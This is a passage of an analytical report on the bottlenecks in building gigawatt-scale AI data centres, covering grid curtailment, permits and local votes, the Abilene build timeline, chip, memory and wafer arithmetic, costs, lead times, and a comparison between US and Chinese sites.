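| Share of the year's electricity given up | New load across the 22 regions | Hours a year with some cut | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
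| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |

Cuts of 0.25 percent equal 22 hours of complete shutdown, but they are spread over 85 hours and reduce the new load's power by about a quarter on average during those hours, so the site can often keep most of its chips running.

The 76 gigawatts is an upper estimate because, as the paper acknowledges, the method assumes that power can flow freely within each region. In practice, a site behind a full transmission line can't draw on a spare power station elsewhere. A region also may not be able to match its past peak on a given day, because power stations close for maintenance in spring and autumn and can fail in extreme weather, as many in Texas did in the cold of February 2021. If demand stayed near the peak for much more of the year, there would be less time for repairs. Data centers are also competing with factories and electric cars for this spare capacity,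 which can be allocated only once.

Losing 0.25 percent of a year's computing to power cuts at a one-gigawatt site wastes about $24 million of capital, less than a one-day delay would. The cuts are a problem for the owner mainly because many cloud customers pay for uninterrupted computing. Batteries or generators can supply power during the cuts, although air permits often limit how long diesel generators may run.

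Small trials suggest that AI software can respond quickly enough. In Phoenix in 2025, Emerald AI cut the power use of a 256-GPU cluster by 25 percent for three hours while important jobs kept running. A gigawatt site has thousands of times as many chips, and nobody has published a comparable test at that size.

Regulators have moved quickly since the Duke study. A 2025 Texas law requires that the grid operator be able to cut off large new sites in an emergency. In December 2025, FERC ordered PJM to offer "non-firm" service, under which a customer accepts that power will not always be available. Climate Solutions Law reports that in January 2026 FERC also approved rules for large loads, and the new power plants that would supply them, on the Southwest Power Pool grid, which serves much of the central United States.

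The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* estimates that flexible connections and better use of existing lines could make room for up to 1,600 of the 2,500 gigawatts in connection queues worldwide. Data centres would get only part of that capacity, because the figures also include wind farms, solar parks and batteries.

### Permits, workers, water and neighbours

Most large campuses open one building at a time. Contractors can pour foundations for one building while they roof a second and wire a third. The owner earns money from the finished buildings before the rest are done and can put newer chips into the later ones.

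The electrical work needs many skilled people for a short time. Crusoe had thousands of workers at Abilene around the clock. An American electrician usually trains for four or five years, so contractors cannot simply hire more when several campuses start at once. Instead, they bring in crews from other states, pay overtime, or have factories assemble whole electrical rooms and deliver them by truck.

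Permits can take days or years. Texas approved a 360-megawatt gas plant at Abilene six days after Crusoe applied. In New Jersey, the developer of a site for Microsoft has repeatedly failed to get a "minor" air permit for 400 megawatts of gas engines, and applying for a "major" one would take years, Cleanview reports. At Colossus 2, xAI put its turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. At the first Colossus site, the original permit covered 15 turbines, but aerial photographs showed as many as 35.

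Water use depends on the cooling design. Evaporating a kilogram of water removes about 2.4 megajoules of heat, so a site that removed a gigawatt of heat entirely by evaporation would use about 36 million litres a day. At least six of OpenAI's seven Stargate sites will avoid this by circulating the same liquid in a closed loop, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). In hot weather, closed loops generally need more electricity than evaporative cooling, which is partly why Epoch AI expects Shackelford to draw 2 gigawatts for 1.4 gigawatts of IT power. A developer who saves water to satisfy the neighbours therefore needs a larger power supply.

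Many neighbours object anyway. In June 2026 Monterey Park, California, voted 86 percent to 14 to ban data centres, which stopped at least one project that was nearly ready to build, according to CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026).

On 3 November, voters elsewhere sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local measures in ten states, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents mostly complained about electricity bills, water and air pollution.

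The measures differed a lot. Ballotpedia reports that in Janesville, Wisconsin, the proposal was to let residents vote on any project above $450 million at a former car factory, where a developer wanted to build an 800-megawatt campus. A local vote rarely affects a site that is already running. Developers can look for another town, but they may then have to start again with the land, permits and grid study.

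### Abilene, from bare ground to 824 megawatts

The Abilene campus has eight buildings of 103 megawatts each. The energy company Lancium had secured the land by about 2021, originally for bitcoin mining, and the site got a 200-megawatt substation in 2022. Crusoe therefore started with a grid connection that many other developers would still have been waiting for.

The building dates and megawatts below come from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, and the turbine dates from Cleanview.

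| Date | Stage | IT power running |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 200 MW substation built, and expanded in 2024 | 0 |
| May 2024 | Land clearing starts | 0 |
| August 2024 | Crusoe applies for a 360 MW gas plant | 0 |
| December 2024 | Crusoe orders ten turbines | 0 |
| June 2025 | First Nvidia racks arrive | 0 |
| September 2025 | Building 1 opens | 103 MW |
| December 2025 | Building 2 opens | 206 MW |
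| May 2026 | Buildings 3 and 4 open (estimate) | 412 MW |
| July 2026 | A new one-gigawatt substation looks complete | 412 MW |
| September 2026 | Oracle reports six buildings delivered | 618 MW |
| November 2026 | Buildings 7 and 8 open (estimate) | 824 MW |

The first building was working 16 months after land clearing, and the last after 29 months. Because the buildings opened in stages, OpenAI had already received the equivalent of almost five months of the full campus's computing by November.

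The least certain date is May 2026. Satellite images can show roofs and chillers, but not whether the chips inside are working. Buildings 3 and 4 looked finished from above in March, and Epoch AI at first counted them as running. After Oracle posted that only 200 megawatts were in operation, Epoch AI cut its estimate of the site's facility power from about 600 megawatts to 300 (*Changelog*, 2026). Cleanview still considered the two buildings offline in June.

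Even after a building opened, trouble with power and cooling equipment took the site offline for days at a time during its first winter, according to reporting by The Information that Cleanview cites.

Cleanview concludes that grid power beat jet engines, because Amazon's grid-connected New Carlisle campus in Indiana reached a gigawatt first. Colossus 2 complicates that conclusion. In November 2025 Epoch AI forecast when each site would reach a gigawatt of facility power, and its later site records show roughly when they did:

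| Site | Main early power source | Land clearing | Forecast for 1 GW | Reached 1 GW by | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | Grid | February 2024 | January 2026 | March 2026 | 25 |
| Colossus 2 | On-site gas | February 2025 | February 2026 | June 2026 | 16 |
| Abilene | On-site gas and grid | May 2024 | July 2026 | November 2026 | 29 |

Colossus 2 was the fastest of the three and ran on gas, but it also had an existing building and a power-plant site nearby. Its speed therefore does not prove that gas is generally faster, and three sites are too few to separate the effect of the power source from the effects of the builder, the land and the permits. All three ran two to four months behind forecasts made less than a year earlier, when much of the construction was already visible.

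### Announced, under construction and running

Sites well under way can still be far from their planned size. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* puts that campus at 1,037 megawatts of IT power in October 2026 and projects 1,925 in early 2028, although the land for the next 14 buildings was bare in June. Colossus 2 had 946 of its planned 1,531 megawatts. At Shackelford, none of the planned 1,400 megawatts was running in July, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*. These three sites and Abilene together had about half of their planned IT power in operation.

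The share is much lower for Stargate as a whole. OpenAI and its partners plan more than 9 gigawatts of facility power at seven sites, and all seven showed some activity in April 2026. If Abilene is still the only site running, about 12 percent of the total is in operation. Plans also change after construction starts. OpenAI dropped an expansion at Abilene in March, and Microsoft took over the adjacent 900-megawatt site.

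On-site gas plants are at an even earlier stage. An IEA presentation, *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), appears to put the projects in development for American data centres at 47 gigawatts. Satellite images show that developers have started clearing land or building for only about a fifth of the projects.

The gap is widest in the Texas queue, where requests totalled about 439 gigawatts in May. ERCOT, the grid operator, had approved 9.0 gigawatts for energisation by March, and 3.9 gigawatts were running, according to *439 gigawatts are waiting. 3.9 are live* by lli-radar, an independent tracker of ERCOT's data. Many developers asked for power several years ahead, so the share now running, less than 1 percent, does not show how many projects will fail.

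The gap between 9.0 and 3.9 gigawatts is more informative, because these sites already had permission to draw power. ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) measures each operating site by the highest load it has ever drawn, so the gap is not due to periods of low use. Some owners had probably not finished their buildings or filled them with equipment, and others may have asked for more power than they needed.

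## How the quantities fit together: working back from one gigawatt

A site needs about 238,000 of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs and two million stacks of memory to use the gigawatt it has permission to draw. The size of the grid connection determines how many of each part the site needs and how much equipment sits idle when one part runs short.

### The minimum rule

The scarcest part limits the whole site, and a list of parts shows by how much. Suppose that one gigawatt needs an amount a(i) of part i, and that suppliers can deliver S(i) of it. Then:

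running capacity in gigawatts = the smallest value of S(i) ÷ a(i)

A gigawatt of Rubin takes about 2.1 million HBM stacks. A company with 1.7 million stacks can run at most about 0.8 gigawatts, however many GPU dies it buys, because every two dies need eight stacks. More HBM helps only until another input, such as power, becomes the limit.

### From the grid connection to the wafer

This example uses the Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, which Nvidia rates at 227 kilowatts at the highest power setting, MaxP, where each GPU can draw 2,300 watts. The site has a peak PUE of 1.2, which Epoch AI assumes for companies such as Google and Amazon. Chu and colleagues calculate that saving 10 percent of the networking power in a Rubin cluster cuts total power by about 1 percent, so the example allots a tenth of the IT power to the network between the racks.

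Each GPU package holds two compute dies and eight HBM stacks. If each die measures 840 square millimetres, 61 fit on a wafer. The calculation assumes that 70 percent of the dies work (Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* gives a range of 50 to 85 percent) and that 90 percent of packages survive assembly. It also assumes a square interposer about 57 millimetres on a side, so 14 packages fit on each packaging wafer.

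| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Facility power | | 1,000 MW |
| IT power | 1,000 ÷ 1.2 | 833 MW |
| Power for the GPU racks | 833 × 0.9 | 750 MW |
| Racks | 750,000 kW ÷ 227 kW | 3,300 |
| Working GPUs | 3,300 × 72 | 237,600 |
| Packages started | 237,600 ÷ 0.9 | 264,000 |
| HBM4 stacks | 264,000 × 8 | 2.1 million |
| Good compute dies | 264,000 × 2 | 528,000 |
| N3 wafers for those dies | 528,000 ÷ (61 × 0.7) | 12,400 |
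| Packaging wafers | 264,000 ÷ 14 | 18,900 |

At full power the GPUs use 546 of the 1,000 megawatts. Nvidia lists 17.5 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations per second for each GPU, so the site has about 2.1 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI had about 1.7 million at the end of 2025 on 1.9 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A gigawatt of Rubin has more than twice the computing capacity of a gigawatt of OpenAI's older mix of chips.

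### The other silicon in the rack

The 12,400 wafers look too few compared with SemiAnalysis's numbers. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a quarter of the 437,000 smartphone wafers, about 109,000, would yield roughly 700,000 Rubin GPUs. That is 6.4 GPUs per wafer, while the table implies 19. If their estimate counted only the wafers used for compute dies, barely a fifth of the dies on each wafer would end up in a working GPU, which is implausibly low.

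The rack contains a lot of other silicon. Nvidia counts 1,296 chips in it, with each HBM stack as one chip. The descriptions by Chu and colleagues account for all of them:

- 576 HBM stacks
- 144 GPU compute dies, and 144 small dies beside them that handle connections
- 36 Vera processor dies, and 180 small dies around them
- 36 NVLink switches
- 162 network dies
- 18 processor dies that Nvidia reuses from the previous generation, made on N5 technology

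The next table assumes that Nvidia uses N3 for everything except the memory and the reused processors. It also assumes that the Vera and switch dies match the GPU dies in size and yield, and that the small dies average 150 square millimetres. Outside the racks, it includes about 19,000 switch chips in total and 12 optical transceivers per GPU, each with a 60-square-millimetre signal processor.

| Silicon for one gigawatt | N3 wafers |
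|---|---|
| GPU compute dies | 12,400 |
| Vera processor dies | 3,100 |
| NVLink switches | 2,800 |
| Small dies in the racks | 4,800 |
| Switches and optics between racks | 3,600 |
| Total | 26,700 |

The GPU compute dies take less than half of the wafers. Counting all the wafers, the estimate is 8.9 GPUs per wafer, still more than SemiAnalysis's 6.4. The site would therefore need about 27,000 wafers, compared with about 37,000 at the SemiAnalysis rate. A lower yield could explain most of the difference. If only half of the large dies work, as may happen early in production, the site would need about 34,000 wafers. The die sizes are guesses too, so 27,000 to 37,000 is a reasonable range. TSMC would take six to nine days to ship that many N3 wafers at its late 2025 rate.

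Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, gave a much higher figure on the Dwarkesh Podcast in March 2026. He said a gigawatt of Rubin needs about 55,000 wafers of 3-nanometre logic, 6,000 of 5-nanometre logic and 170,000 of DRAM. He may have meant a gigawatt of IT power, with the GPUs at MaxQ, the lower of Nvidia's two standard settings. MaxQ limits each GPU to 1,800 watts and brings the rack down to about 189 kilowatts. A gigawatt would then power about 343,000 GPUs, which would need about 53,500 wafers at his colleagues' conversion of 6.4 GPUs per wafer. That is close to his 55,000, but it is for a site with 44 percent more GPUs.

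The DRAM figure is also plausible. With about 520 memory dies per wafer and a yield of 80 percent, the HBM for the 237,600 GPUs takes about 60,000 wafers. The Vera processors' ordinary memory adds 36,000, assuming it needs a quarter as much wafer area per gigabyte as HBM. Scaled up to 343,000 GPUs, the total is about 140,000 wafers. Memory in storage systems and other servers could account for some of the remaining 30,000.

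### Changing one input at a time

Suppose a company has one gigawatt of power and slightly more of everything else than that power can support. This table shows how many GPUs, in thousands, each supply could support. The supply amounts are invented, but the effects of each change follow from the calculation above.

| | Power | HBM | N3 wafers | Packaging | GPUs running | Scarce part | Next limit |
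|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 238 | 250 | 260 | 280 | 238 | Power | HBM |
| 20% less HBM | 238 | 200 | 260 | 280 | 200 | HBM | Power |
| GPU draws 50% more power | 174 | 250 | 260 | 280 | 174 | Power | HBM |
| Yield of large dies rises to 80% | 238 | 250 | 285 | 280 | 238 | Power | HBM |
| GPU does the same work at 1,800 W | 286 | 250 | 260 | 280 | 250 | HBM | N3 wafers |

With 20 percent less HBM, the company gets 16 percent fewer GPUs rather than 20, because it started with a small surplus of memory. About 158 megawatts of site power then go unused, along with 23 percent of the wafers and 29 percent of the packaging. If the company finds the missing HBM, power becomes the limit again.

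A GPU that draws 50 percent more power raises the rack's power draw to about 310 kilowatts. The site can run only 174,000 of these GPUs, which leaves 30 percent of the HBM unused. Each one has to do at least 36 percent more work than the old GPU to match the old site's output. To use all the HBM, the company would need a 1.4-gigawatt site.

The better die yield adds no computing capacity, because wafers were not the scarce part. A failed package, however, also wastes the HBM in it, so in the case with too little HBM, raising package yield from 90 to 95 percent would increase the number of working GPUs from 200,000 to 211,000.

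A GPU can do more computation per watt by using less power for the same work or by doing more work with the same power. If it does the same work at 1,800 watts instead of 2,300, the site has power for 20 percent more GPUs, but the company has enough HBM for only 5 percent more, so about 125 megawatts go unused. If it does 20 percent more work at 2,300 watts, total computation rises by the full 20 percent, because the company needs no additional GPUs or HBM stacks.

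### What a gigawatt costs

C.C. Wei said on TSMC's *Q3 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025) that customers expected to invest about $50 billion per gigawatt. He would not say how much of that went to TSMC.

A newer estimate can start from Chu and colleagues' February 2026 figure of $3.28 per GPU-hour over four years. That comes to about $115,000 per GPU, including its share of the rack and network, or $27.3 billion for 237,600 GPUs. The hourly figure probably includes some financing, so the purchase price may be lower. An empty building with cooling and a power connection adds about $10 billion, the middle of Cleanview's range.

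The breakdown below uses Epoch AI's prices of $20,000 for an N3 wafer and $17,000 for a packaging wafer. For ordinary memory, it uses the $6.77 per gigabyte that Chu and colleagues assume Nvidia pays. The HBM price is an assumed $15 per gigabyte.

| Part | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| N3 wafers | $0.5 billion | 1% |
| Advanced packaging | $0.3 billion | 1% |
| HBM | $1.1 billion | 3% |
| Ordinary memory for the Vera processors | $1.2 billion | 3% |
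| Everything else in the racks and network, including suppliers' profits | $24.2 billion | 65% |
| Building, cooling and power connection | $10.0 billion | 27% |
| Total | $37.3 billion | 100% |

Memory prices have risen since February. If Nvidia's customers pay 60 percent more for ordinary memory and twice as much for HBM, the total reaches about $39 billion. A site with its own gas plants could cost about $9 billion more, judging by what Crusoe's chief executive said about such projects.

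The $50 billion figure may still hold, depending on what the gigawatt measures. If it measures IT power, the facility needs 1.2 gigawatts. At February's prices, that facility costs about $45 billion with the GPUs at MaxP and $51 billion at MaxQ, which lets more GPUs fit.

Rubin costs about 45 percent more per GPU than the GB300, according to Chu and colleagues, but its power rating is 64 percent higher. Accelerator cost per watt has therefore fallen slightly.

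On these numbers, TSMC's wafers and packaging account for about 2 percent of the investment. Doubling the price of the N3 wafers would raise the total by less than 2 percent. But a company missing a tenth of those wafers, worth about $50 million, cannot use a tenth of the site, worth $3.7 billion. Buyers of scarce parts therefore care much more about delivery than price.

The contrast is even greater for lithography. Dylan Patel estimates that the chips for a gigawatt need about 2 million EUV exposures. A machine that exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 percent of the time can do about 590,000 a year, so about three and a half machines can supply a gigawatt a year. Together they cost about $1.2 billion and can make chips for another gigawatt the following year, but ASML can add capacity only slowly.

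### Replacing one part with another

The minimum rule assumes a fixed recipe, but companies can change the recipe at a price.

A company short of power can buy more GPUs and run them at a lower power setting, as the operator of the 100-megawatt GB200 cluster did. At the lower setting, MaxQ, the example site has room for about 286,000 GPUs instead of 238,000. Chu and colleagues say that MaxP increases rack power by 20 percent but performance by much less. If each GPU performs 5 percent worse at MaxQ, the site's total output still rises by 14 percent. The extra GPUs cost about $5.5 billion, roughly as much as expanding the original site by 14 percent.

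Nvidia advertises a still higher number, 400 GPUs per megawatt of site power, or 400,000 per gigawatt. It assumes a PUE of 1.1, cooling water at 45°C, inference work, and software that moves unused power between racks. The same megawatt would run 288 GPUs at MaxP if the network used no power. Nvidia's 400 is 39 percent more than that, in line with the company's promise of "up to 40%".

Nvidia reports that in an inference test, the software cut the power reserved for a Vera Rubin rack from 136 to 101 kilowatts without reducing its output. The rack is rated at 227 kilowatts, so this workload needed much less power than the rack can draw. Training leaves less room for such savings. A site with 400,000 GPUs also needs 68 percent more HBM and compute dies than the one in the example.

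A company short of HBM can give some GPUs less memory. If it has enough HBM for 200,000 GPUs with 288 gigabytes each, but enough power for 237,600, it could run all 237,600 by giving 192 gigabytes to 113,000 of them and 288 to the rest. As with Nvidia's shorter stacks, the company gains arithmetic throughput and bandwidth but no room for more copies of a large model, and it needs almost a fifth more compute dies and packages.

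Moving wafers from phones to accelerators relieves only the logic shortage. The 700,000 GPUs in the SemiAnalysis example would still need 6.2 million HBM stacks and about 2.9 gigawatts of facility power at MaxP.

Older chips are useful too. Chiam and colleagues reported in March that rental prices were still rising for Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, the generation before Blackwell. But older chips do much less computing per megawatt than Rubin chips, so keeping them makes most sense where power is plentiful.

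Making new chips on old production lines is harder. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, suggested using 7-nanometre fabs if EUV machines ran short. He said Nvidia's 7-nanometre A100 can do about a third as many 16-bit operations per second as its newer B100, and that some of the difference comes from better design rather than smaller transistors. Dylan Patel replied that comparing operations per second understates the gap. Large models run on many chips at once, and data moves far more slowly between chips than within them. He said that at 100 tokens a second, Blackwell outperforms Hopper by about 20 times on models such as DeepSeek, although the two use the same process generation.

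That example also supports the host's argument, because better links and system design must explain most of a 20-fold gap between chips of the same generation. A new 7-nanometre accelerator could copy some of those improvements, but it would still put less computing on each die and use more power for the same work. Dylan Patel thinks companies might build such chips if they get desperate enough for computing capacity. The chips would probably need HBM too, so they would help only if advanced logic was scarce while memory and power were not.

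## When parts arrive at different times: lead times, idle equipment and moving shortages

A company can order the right quantity of every part for a gigawatt site and still have billions of dollars of equipment sitting idle, because cooling units can arrive in about six months while a large gas turbine may take five years.

### Lead times side by side

In 2025 Epoch AI estimated how long an AI company would have to wait for computing capacity at different levels of spending. With less than $30 million, it could rent GPUs almost immediately. With up to $1 billion, it could buy GPUs and wait about half a year for them. Above that, it would need a new data centre, then a power plant as spending rose further, and at around $300 billion a new fab. The table lists these estimates beside later evidence, mostly from 2026.

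| Item | Epoch AI, 2025 | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rented GPUs | About 0 | Very few free in March 2026 |
| Purchased accelerators | 0.5 years | About half a year to make, but buyers have claimed the HBM for 2027 |
| Cooling equipment | Not listed | 26–40 weeks |
| Power semiconductors | Not listed | About 30 weeks at some makers |
| Data centre | 1–2 years | Under 2 years for the largest sites to start operating |
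| Gigawatt data centre | 2–3 years | 16–29 months at the first three sites |
| Large transformers | Not listed | 128 weeks on average, 3–5 years for the biggest |
| Grid connection | Not listed | Up to 7 years in northern Virginia |
| Large power plant | 2–3 years | 5–7 years for a combined-cycle gas plant |
| Major fab upgrade | 2 years | Depends on free cleanroom space |
| New fab | 4–5 years | Almost 5 years in Arizona, at most 20 months in Tainan |

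The cooling figure is from *Supply chain*, a survey of North American suppliers by the construction consultancy Linesight. SemiMedia's *Power semiconductor lead times hit 30 weeks as AI drives 800V shift* (2026) covers the chips that convert electricity inside power supplies. The transformer figures are from The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines*, which also reports that some switchgear makers are fully booked through 2028.

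Epoch AI's estimates for data centres have held up well. But the range of 16 to 29 months comes from the first three sites to reach a gigawatt, which were therefore probably built faster than average. Epoch AI also mentions Meta's Hyperion, a site of more than 1.5 gigawatts with a lead time of four to five years. xAI, however, finished the first Colossus in 122 days, partly because it moved into an existing factory.

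The estimate for power plants was too short. Epoch AI chose the low end of the two to six years that large American plants had historically taken because it thought demand from AI might overcome some of the usual obstacles, but that demand instead filled the turbine makers' order books.

Accelerators still take about half a year to manufacture, but only customers who already have a place in the queue can expect to get them that soon. In March, Chiam and colleagues asked every smaller cloud company they knew for a small GPU cluster and found that other customers had taken all the capacity. A newcomer who places a large order in December 2026 may have to wait until 2028 for the memory, unless another customer gives up some of its supply.

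### Which steps can overlap

Most of these waits can run at the same time. A factory can wind the transformers while builders put up the hall and TSMC processes the wafers. Developers can also apply for permits before they have the money to build. The opening date is therefore:

opening date = latest of (chips delivered, hall finished, power connected) + installation and testing

Within each branch the order is fixed. TSMC can't package an accelerator before it has both the die and the HBM, and contractors can't connect a rack before the coolant pipes are in place. They can test an empty hall's power and cooling with load banks, large electric heaters that stand in for the racks, but the final tests need the real machines. Several buildings can go up at once, although Epoch AI notes that a developer may want to learn from the first before committing to the rest.

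Suppose that a company wants a grid-powered site to open in January 2030. Counting back from that date with the 2026 lead times gives these deadlines:

| Latest date | Step |
|---|---|
| Early 2027 | Agree on wafer supply with TSMC and order the large transformers |
| January 2028 | Start construction |
| Mid-2028 | Order the cooling equipment |
| Early 2029 | TSMC starts the wafers |
| October 2029 | Racks arrive |

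The company has to commit to its transformer and wafer orders about a year before construction starts. If the utility needs seven years to connect the site, the company should have applied in 2022 or early 2023. A large gas turbine reserved in 2026 would not arrive until 2031.

Uncertainty makes the wait longer still. If the chips, the hall and the power can each be up to six months late, with every delay equally likely, each will be three months late on average. But the site has to wait for the latest of the three:

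average delay of the latest = longest delay × n ÷ (n + 1)

With three such parts, the site is 4.5 months late on average, and with ten it is almost 5.5 months late. A project can therefore miss its date by months even when no supplier is unusually late.

### What six months of waiting costs

The Rubin site in the one-gigawatt example has about $27.3 billion of GPUs, racks and network equipment in a building that costs about $10 billion, including cooling and the power connection. The chips could arrive six months before there is power to run them, or the powered hall could be ready six months before the chips arrive.

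Assume that the computing equipment loses its value evenly over four years and the hall over 20, and that the owner pays 8 percent a year for capital. Then:

cost of waiting = price × (1 ÷ life in years + interest rate) × years of waiting

| | Chips wait for power | Powered hall waits for chips |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the idle equipment | $27.3 billion | $10 billion |
| Depreciation over six months | $3.4 billion | $0.25 billion |
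| Cost of capital | $1.1 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Total | $4.5 billion | $0.65 billion |
| Extra loss if a better chip arrives | $5.7 billion | None |
| Total with a better chip | $10.2 billion | $0.65 billion |

The new chip in this example does 50 percent more work for the same price, so nobody should pay more than two-thirds of the original price for the old chips. That makes them worth $18.2 billion. Six months of ordinary depreciation would have left them at $23.9 billion, so the extra loss is $5.7 billion. The owner of the empty hall can avoid this loss by installing the new chips. The table leaves out missed sales because both sites open six months late.

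The extra loss could be much smaller during a shortage. When even old Hopper GPUs rent for more than they used to, a better chip does not immediately make its predecessor cheap. Chips, unlike an empty hall, can also be moved, so an owner without power can lend or sell them to a company that has power.

The hall may cost more than $10 billion. *The AI Bullwhip* (Tunguz, 2026), written by a venture capitalist who invests in technology companies, puts data centres at upwards of $20 billion per gigawatt. At that price, the six-month wait would cost $1.3 billion, which is still less than a third of what the idle chips cost before any better chip appears.

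So having power too early is usually cheaper than having chips too early. On the first set of numbers, keeping a powered hall empty for almost three and a half years would waste as much money as leaving the chips unplugged for six months. Power also takes longer to get, which is another reason to start with it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said he does not want to buy too many GPUs of a single Nvidia generation, Wccftech reports.

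A company with chips on order may still prefer to take them, because refusing a delivery can mean going to the back of the queue.

### Packaging, memory and then logic

The part in shortest supply has changed several times since 2023:

| Period | Scarce part | Main evidence | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Finished GPUs | H100 rental prices above $9 an hour | Still scarce |
| Late 2024 to early 2025 | Packaging | Four US designers bought nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output | Easier, still tight |
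| From 2025 | HBM | The same four made 97 percent of purchases by the last quarter | Buyers have claimed the 2027 supply |
| 2026 | N3 logic | Fabs expected to run above their rated capacity | Short into 2027 |
| Alongside | Power and buildings | Grid queues, long waits for equipment, chips in storage | Still short in many places |

The rental price is from Tunguz. The evidence for packaging and memory comes mostly from Epoch AI's estimates of the share of supply that chip designers bought. By that measure, logic was less of a limit than packaging or memory until 2026.

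For memory, the share alone is weak evidence of a shortage. It rose partly because US export controls shut out Chinese buyers, which would have happened even if HBM were plentiful. Customers' offers to pay for SK hynix's production lines are stronger evidence, because companies do not normally buy machines for a supplier that has spare stock.

The evidence for N3 is more direct because TSMC itself says it cannot meet demand. In January, Wei told investors that the company would have to work "extremely hard" in 2026 and 2027 to narrow the gap.

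Tunguz adds other server parts to the list. Intel's average price for server processors rose 27 percent as AI agents increased demand, contract prices for business solid-state drives rose 80 percent in one quarter, and Western Digital and Seagate sold all their 2026 output of large hard disks. In February, TechInsights (2026) reported that flash memory makers were shipping virtually everything they produced and still could not meet demand.

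According to Tunguz, relieving one shortage shifts the bottleneck to the next component years later. The packaging shortage fits this pattern, because TSMC needed more HBM once it could assemble more packages. The N3 shortage fits less well, because memory was still scarce when the main accelerator families moved to N3 at the same time. By late 2026 the industry had several shortages at once.

### Chips or power

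In January 2026 a Citigroup analyst asked Wei how TSMC judged whether data centres would have enough electricity. Wei said a cloud company had told him that it started working on its power supply five or six years earlier, and that now "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck", according to TSMC's transcript. The company asked him not to worry about anything else. Wei said TSMC had also looked at turbines, nuclear plants, racks and cooling systems, and he described the situation as "so far, so good".

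Three months earlier, Nadella had said nearly the opposite. TechRadar's *You may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory* reports him saying that Microsoft had chips in inventory that it could not plug in. He said his problem was a lack of "warm shells", buildings ready for the hardware, not the supply of chips.

Construction data support Nadella. Developers expected to open about 12 gigawatts of data centres in the United States in 2026, but only about a third of that was under active construction, according to Sightline Climate figures in Tom's Hardware's *Half of planned US data center builds have been delayed or canceled*. Large sites usually take more than a year to build, so most of the other 8 gigawatts could not have opened on time. Tom's Hardware puts electrical equipment at less than 10 percent of a data centre's cost, yet one missing piece can stop the project. (Tunguz's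 figures imply a larger share, about a fifth of the cost of a site with its chips.)

The two sides disagree partly because they describe different moments. In February 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman was complaining of a shortage of GPUs, according to *What if we run out of capacity*, Tunguz's collection of remarks by technology executives. Nadella complained about buildings that October, and in March 2026 Chiam and colleagues wrote that the industry had moved from shortages of packaging and power into a "silicon shortage phase".

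But power remained a problem. In February 2026 Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, said that constraints on power, land and supply chains kept him up at night. In October Wei said that the gap between wafer supply and demand was still large, Yicai reported. A month later DIGITIMES's *China's AI data center catch-up hinges on three US policy scenarios* (2026) described American projects delayed by grid connections and environmental reviews, with new uncertainty after the Texas governor's election.

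Differences between companies explain more. The cloud company that Wei quoted had secured its power years in advance, while Microsoft was short of finished buildings. A large company can have chips in a warehouse in one state and a half-empty hall in another at the same time. Location also matters, because waits for a grid connection differ by years.

The speakers also had an interest in the explanations they gave. A cloud company that wants more wafers has a strong incentive to tell TSMC that wafers are the only problem. Nadella was responding to worries about a glut of computing capacity, and a shortage of buildings is a reassuring explanation for chips in storage.

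Stalled projects are an imperfect measure of the power shortage, because the buyer may be able to install the chips somewhere else. Idle equipment is a more useful indicator. If power limited total computing capacity, accelerators would pile up and buyers would eventually cut their orders, whereas a chip shortage would leave powered halls empty.

The evidence suggests that chips are the main shortage in 2026. TSMC's customers kept raising their orders, Nvidia sold $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in their first quarter, and cloud companies had rented out even their older GPUs. But nobody publishes a count of accelerators in storage, and the Texas sites that draw less power than they are allowed may be unfinished rather than short of chips.

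Chip and memory supply probably limited how much AI computing capacity could be added in 2026, while power and construction probably determined which companies could use their share of the chips and memory, and where. The overall limit could shift to power as the new N3 fabs open in 2027 and 2028, because many grid connections won't be ready by then.

### Horinger, where power is plentiful

Chinese companies lack advanced chips because of US export controls. However, they are largely free of power constraints, labour shortages and protests, and they routinely finish 100-megawatt data centres in under 12 months, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026). China's national grid companies plan to invest more than $746 billion between 2026 and 2030.

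Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI sites. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate that it has 81,000 H100-equivalents (90 percent range 36,000 to 141,000), about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. They worked out the site's power from cooling equipment visible in satellite images and then estimated which Huawei chips had been available to fill the buildings.

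The gap has two parts:

| | Horinger | Colossus 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 170 MW | 946 MW | 5.6 |
| H100-equivalents per MW | 476 | 1,180 | 2.5 |
| H100-equivalents | 81,000 | 1,112,000 | 14 |

Colossus 2 has 5.6 times as much power as Horinger and gets about 2.5 times as much computing from each megawatt. With Huawei's current chips, Horinger would need about 2.3 gigawatts of IT power to match Colossus 2.

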